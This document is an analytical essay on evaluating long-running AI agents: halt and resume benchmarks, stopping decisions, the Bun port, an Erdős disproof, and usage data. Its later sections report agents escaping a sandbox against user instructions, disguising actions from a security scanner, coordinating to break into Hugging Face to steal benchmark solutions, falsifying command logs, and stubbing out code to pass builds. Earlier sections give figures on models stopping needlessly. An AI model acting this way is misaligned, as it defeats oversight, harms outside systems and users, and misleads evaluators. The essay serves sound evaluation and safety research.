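Claude 4 Sonnet's result is harder to interpret. It quit in 72% of runs, yet its helpfulness hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed or handled badly. That fits Claude 4 Sonnet's low baseline helpfulness score of about 1 out of 3, but the score isn't a completion rate and doesn't show how many good results the agent gave up.

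Frequent quitting isn't the same as safety either. GPT-5 scored higher for safety with no mention of quitting in its instructions than all but two of the other models did when their instructions required it. It was also far more helpful than those two. A model that can resolve an ambiguity by checking a record has less need to quit.

ToolEmu's scenarios are designed to be risky, so they can't show how often its instructions on when to quit would stop an agent from doing ordinary work. One condition for quitting is that the agent can't rule out negative consequences. Nobody can rule them out for a database migration, so an agent that took this condition literally would never start one.

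### Changing the request during a run

Users often want an agent to do something slightly different rather than stop. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built the InterruptBench benchmark from 165 tasks on simulated websites. The user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail when the agent is about 60% of the way through its original sequence of actions. The agent keeps its progress and must meet the revised request.

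When the user interrupted to add a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 55% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 38% and Mistral Large 3 on 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the interruption. Agents in the comparison runs had to satisfy the final request without ever receiving the extra information. They succeeded less often, which shows that the interrupted agents used the update. To measure how much the late arrival hurt the interrupted agents, Zou and colleagues would also need runs in which the agent had the full request from the start.

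Withdrawing a detail is a weaker test, because the comparison agents, which were never told about the change, often satisfied the final request anyway. It also differs from a halt because the task continues.

### Resuming after a pause

An agent can easily satisfy the rule against restarting without permission by never restarting. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial voice agents, all 2026 versions, could continue after an interruption. In some trials, a simulated user asked the agent to pause while it was reading out a five-item report, then returned. In other trials, the user interrupted with a question.

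The agents resumed the report after 74% of the pauses. They answered every question, but returned to the report after only 49% of them. GPT Live 1.0 resumed after all 20 pauses and left nothing out. Realtime 2 resumed after only one of 20. Gemini 3.8 Live resumed after 18, but 43% of the items in its reports never reached the user in full. An evaluator therefore has to check both whether the agent resumes and what it does afterwards.

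He and colleagues also had users withdraw one of five requests while the agents were working on them. Four of the agents left the withdrawn result out of their report in at least 85% of trials, compared with 40% for GPT Live 1.0. This doesn't show whether the agents cancelled the work itself. An agent could omit the result but still let the job finish, which would fail the criterion on pending operations.

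Overall success rates can hide trouble with resuming. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots that had to break off a series of navigation tasks, carry out a more urgent one, and then continue. On one set of tasks, the paper's new method succeeded more often overall than an older one (51.7% against 49.6%), but less often on the tasks that came straight after an interruption (49.0% against 56.1%).

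### An agent that always stops

An agent that ends every run before its first command would get a perfect score on all five criteria without migrating a single customer. It would take no action after a halt signal, leave no pending operations, keep the database consistent, never restart, and truthfully report that it had done nothing.

To detect this, the evaluator has to run the same tasks without a halt signal and report the completion rate beside the stop rate:

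| Agent | Stops when asked | Completes the task when not asked to stop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Never stops | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops half the time at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, server check | 80% | 100% | 180% |
| GPT-4o mini, server check | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the signal has no effect on an agent, the two rates can't add up to more than 100%, because a run can't both stop early and complete the task. Gemini's total of 180% is therefore good evidence that it responded to the halt. GPT-4o mini's total is what an agent that never saw the notice would get. The sum only checks for responsiveness, and an evaluator should still publish both rates, since a company may care much more about one than the other.

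Jia and colleagues made a similar check on 224 episodes per model, drawn from all the types of risk they studied. The safer models generally got more done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved unsafely in 0.9% of episodes and at least partly completed 53.6% of the tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B behaved unsafely in 92.9% and completed 16.5%. Refusing to work therefore doesn't explain the low-risk models' scores.

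Some of the safer models, however, stopped too often. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or stopped in 25.9% of episodes when a safe way forward was available, compared with 17.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.9% for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 also had the highest completion rate, 62.5%, but it behaved unsafely in 16.1% of episodes. A company choosing between these models must decide how much unnecessary stopping to accept in return for fewer unsafe actions.

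### When the shorter run is better

Suppose that 20 minutes into the migration, an agent discovers that the backup is damaged. It stops and asks for a new one. Another agent ignores the damage, works for ten hours, passes four of the five stages and then corrupts the customer records, which nobody can restore. The second run is 30 times as long and has a much higher progress score, but the company would be far better off with the first.

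Whether an agent should stop depends on its chance of success, the value of success, and the cost of failure. Suppose a successful migration is worth 10,000 euros, a corrupted database costs 40,000, and stopping costs nothing. An agent with a 70% chance of success should stop, because the expected value of continuing is 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 40,000 = −5,000 euros. Continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80%. If the agent could work on a private copy, a failure would cost little more than the computing time, so the agent should usually keep trying.

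A longer run can waste money even if it does no damage. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an average of 1,699 more tokens per task when users added a requirement than in the comparison runs. About 93% of these tokens went to tasks that it failed both with and without the new requirement. Ending those runs early would have saved most of the extra cost without losing any successes, although nobody could have known at the time which runs would fail.

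Agents can also give up too soon, as seven models did on the same legal task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. To tell whether a stop was premature, an evaluator can save the state when the agent quits, then run the agent several times from isolated copies of that state with instructions to continue. The agent should have continued if most of these runs finish the migration safely, and it was right to stop if most of them corrupt the data.

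## Long runs in real use and what their records show

In real use, an evaluator can seldom restore a saved state and rerun the job. The evaluator usually has one result, the developer's description of it, and whatever records the developer kept. How much anyone can conclude from the run depends on those records.

### A code base ported in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days from start to merge.

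Sumner set up about 50 workflows, most of which used the same cycle: one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for bugs in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning. About 64 agents worked at once at the peak, so the 11 days are the length of the whole project, not of any one agent's run.

Sumner also prepared and supervised the agents' work. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full translation, the agents started disrupting each other's work with version-control commands, so he had the instructions changed to forbid this. Later, some agents made the code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. For most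 of the 11 days, he read the outputs and had the workflows changed when he found a problem. Without his supervision, the agents might have worked just as long and produced a program full of stand-ins.

The evidence for the result is strong. Bun already had a test suite that works whichever language Bun is written in, with 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million assertions on Linux. The port passed it on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

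It still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the agents had set the size of a memory block to 64 as a temporary value, to be replaced in a later phase with the original 2,048. The temporary value stayed in the code through all the later stages, and the test suite didn't catch it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached that limit. A wrong column type might go unnoticed in the same way in the database migration.

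Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the port since June. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so outside checks are useful. The software developer Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than the latest official release's. This supports the claim that the port is in use, but does not show how many errors remain.

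### A disproof in geometry

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, with an exponent that approaches 1 as n increases when the maximum is written as a power of n. The model found arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

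OpenAI reports that external mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the model as designed to work autonomously for very long periods, but did not give the length of this run.

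| | Bun port | Unit distance disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 days for the project | None given in OpenAI's July account |
| Who checked the result | Existing test suite, reviewing agents, Sumner | External mathematicians, plus two people named by the blog Computational Complexity (2026) |
| Failed attempts | Several false starts, described in detail | None given in the July account |
| Parallel agents | About 64 at the peak | None given in the July account |
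| Human help | One engineer monitored the agents and changed the workflows | One person used the model; the July account doesn't describe any help |
| Cost | About $165,000 at API prices | None given in the July account |
| Logs | History of 6,502 commits (saved changes) | Published proof; no run log in the July account |

A mathematician can check the proof without a record of how the model found it, and the conjecture is false even if the model needed a thousand attempts or a lot of help. But judging how often the model could do such work, or how much of it the model did alone, requires the information for the rows that the July account leaves empty.

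### The runs nobody announces

On 5 May, while the agents were still working, Sumner told critics on the forum Hacker News that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". The blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* quotes this comment and notes that the merge came nine days later. If the port had failed, he probably would not have written an announcement with a table of costs and test results.

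Suppose 20 teams each try a project of this size, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 88%. A reader who sees only an announcement of success can't tell whether the success rate was 10% or 90%.

Gorman (2026), a trainer of programmers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* that many of the announced successes are failures too. In his view, agents often break the code, report success and carry on, and nobody notices. He says this is usually exposed by mutation testing, in which a programmer deliberately introduces small faults to see whether the tests catch them. The teams behind Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor ran long experiments in which agents built a C compiler and a web browser, and Gorman says neither program worked.

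Gorman gives no counts, so it is hard to judge how common such failures are. His narrower claim, that nobody has corroborated *reliable* long runs without human intervention, is consistent with both cases above. An engineer closely supervised the Bun port, and a single proof can't show how often such runs succeed. His prediction that this kind of technology will probably never run reliably without human intervention needs much more evidence than two failed projects.

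### How long agents work between human turns

Usage data avoid some of this selection because they include ordinary jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

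Turn length rose smoothly. If it measured capability, it should have jumped when Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic suggests that it rose because users came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious work, and benefited from product improvements. Turn length later fell, but the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, so the fall does not suggest that the models got worse.

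Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes for the same work.

Users also shorten turns by interrupting the agent. New users do so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

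The longest turns therefore come disproportionately from users who trust the agent and from jobs that need few questions. Some may also come from agents that were stuck while nobody was watching. The data cover interactive sessions, mainly in software. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but these were also interactive, so they can't show how agents perform in unattended jobs.

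OpenAI's usage data measure task length in human working time. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

Suppose researchers gave agents 100 such tasks and the agents completed 60, 32 of them with help. The success rate of the agents and researchers together is 60%. The agents' success rate without help would be between 28% and 60%, because they might have completed some of the 32 anyway. To narrow that range, OpenAI would have to withhold help on a random sample of similar tasks.

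OpenAI's figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an AI classifier judged the rest. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, probably favoring those they expect an agent to complete. The figures show how well agents do the work people give them, which may be easier for agents than a random sample of research tasks.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. This figure totals the agents' run time across the organisation and doesn't measure how much useful work they did.

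### Persistence inside OpenAI

During limited internal use, the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture often kept trying after it met a restriction in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent works, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met such a restriction.

OpenAI describes an evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being tested found a real improvement. Its user had told it to post the results only to an internal channel, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and published its method. Earlier models had given up on publishing. If OpenAI had stopped the new model after half an hour, the evaluation would probably have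 missed the problem.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in several record-breaking entries. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the submission and credited it. Without that credit, an evaluator could easily have attributed the whole improvement to Opus. State lineage can extend beyond a single company and continue in other people's work after a submission is closed.

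In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked one attempt, the model disguised the next so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. This purpose was explicit in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour, so it paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. OpenAI says the model then remained aligned for longer, but gives no figures for the size of the effect.

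A new monitor reviews all of the agent's actions so far, known as its trajectory. If it finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

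OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this test is limited because the model may not repeat the same action in a replay. Its choices are partly random, and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. Suppose the monitor correctly raises an alarm in 14 of 20 replays. It missed one case if the model misbehaved again in 15 replays, but six if the model misbehaved in all 20. OpenAI publishes neither these counts nor a false alarm rate. The replays also come from known incidents, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour, which the earlier evaluations had missed.

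OpenAI's severity ratings are debatable too. In one incident it rates as low-severity, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but on a faster machine it might have destroyed hours of work.

### When every action looks acceptable

OpenAI concludes from these incidents that monitoring a long run requires more than checking each action. In the database migration, the agent may have permission to read customer records, create temporary files and upload test reports. If it copies 500 customers' addresses into a temporary file and uploads that file as a test report, it has published private data using only permitted kinds of action. To catch this, a monitor needs the file's state lineage, which shows that its contents came from the customer table.

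Averages over single actions can also make long runs look safer than they are. Through its public API, Anthropic sees the actions of many companies' agents but can't reliably link them into sessions. It estimates that 0.8% of these actions are irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a run of 500 actions would have a 98% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so the share of 500-action runs that include one is likely to be lower, but nobody can calculate it without linking the actions.

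A monitor that reviews whole trajectories can still raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one action in a thousand, it would interrupt a run of 5,000 actions about five times, and users might learn to approve everything. OpenAI says the first version of its monitor was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often.

### The Hugging Face attack, seen through three sets of records

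In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified software vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it had been affected. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It had records of the agents' work, but nobody had connected those records with the breach.

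OpenAI published its account of the persistent model on the same day, saying it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to that model. The attack doesn't directly contradict this because it came from evaluation runs, but monitoring one deployment provides little reassurance about agents running elsewhere in the company.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attackers had used. Its report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), concludes that "the agent" was trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but together they opened a way in. A reviewer who read the failed requests one at a time might have dismissed nearly all of them.

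Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reached a different explanation after gaining access to the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

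The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible with the specified vulnerability. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. A persistent agent with an impossible task can run for days without getting closer to a legitimate solution.

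The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. Hugging Face's action log recorded what the attackers did to its systems, but not this reasoning or how many separate agents were involved.

### What METR could not establish

Some limits on METR's access affect its conclusions. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR therefore could not determine whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

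METR's report also depended on which transcripts it received. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, including those of nearly every agent known to have used the main message board. METR substantially revised its report after seeing them. For example, METR had thought the word "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, but it was part of the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others.

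METR estimates that even the larger set included only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and resets of the agents' containers had erased parts of others. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record by making the log show one command while the system executed another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR can't rule out subtler ones, because successful tampering might leave no visible trace.

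More than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were too much for people to read in six days, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. About 5% of the agents in the attack were based on the same model. METR found no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The number of participants and the main sequence of events are probably more reliable than any single account of an agent's motives.

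### What visibility requires

These cases suggest which records an evaluator needs:

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions in force | The contest submission looks normal without the user's instruction to post only internally |
| Actions and outputs with exact times, stored beyond the agent's reach | METR had to reconstruct times and found altered commands |
| Reasoning and messages between agents | They changed the explanation of the Hugging Face attack |
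| Effects on outside systems | Contestants kept using the published method after OpenAI closed the submission |
| Human help, with its time and content | A count of interventions doesn't show how much each one contributed |
| Abandoned attempts | An announcement of the surviving result hides them |
| Alarms, pauses and decisions to continue | Without them nobody can calculate how often the monitor is wrong |

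An agent's written reasoning can explain an action, but it doesn't prove a motive, because the text may be incomplete or misleading. An evaluator should compare it with what the agent did.

Different readers need different parts of the record. A user needs a short, current view and a way to pause the run. The developer needs to compare runs, since no single transcript would have shown that 1,200 agents were using the same message board. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs to find out quickly whose agent it was. Outside investigators need enough access to choose their own samples, or they may see only the runs that the developer already considers suspicious.

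Wider access to transcripts could expose customers' data, passwords and trade secrets. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers can't manually inspect the usage data behind their study, and OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning METR could publish. Outside investigators could instead read the full record under confidentiality and publish their findings, as METR did, but readers must then trust the investigators and the terms of their access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

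### When the length of a run does count

The best reason to consider run length is that some results take sustained work. During the Bun port, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. All the Linux tests passed a day and a half later, and the Windows tests took almost another day. If Sumner had stopped the agents when the code first compiled, he would have had a program that crashed on startup. The test suite confirmed the progress made in the later days, so the system's ability to keep making useful repairs was part of its capability.

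That credit belongs jointly to the model, the workflows and the engineer, and it doesn't depend on the run having lasted 11 days. Sumner had forgotten to give the machine a faster disk, and a single slow search could freeze it for minutes. With better hardware, the agents could have done the same work in less time. The work was sustained because each stage depended on the one before, from translating the code to getting the program to compile, start and finally pass its tests.

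The case that persistence made the difference in the Erdős proof is plausible but less complete. OpenAI built the model for very long runs, and it produced a result that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. OpenAI could test the role of persistence by giving the same model the same problem with several time limits and reporting how often it found a valid proof under each. If it succeeded only under the longest limits, persistence would be part of the explanation. If it succeeded as often in an hour, something else, such as its mathematical knowledge, would explain the result.

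The contest submission is further evidence of persistence. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox, while earlier models gave up. This demonstrates a capability, even though the user had told the model not to publish. An evaluator who measures only how often a persistent agent finishes its work would miss that the agent can use the same ability to bypass restrictions and act against the user's instructions.
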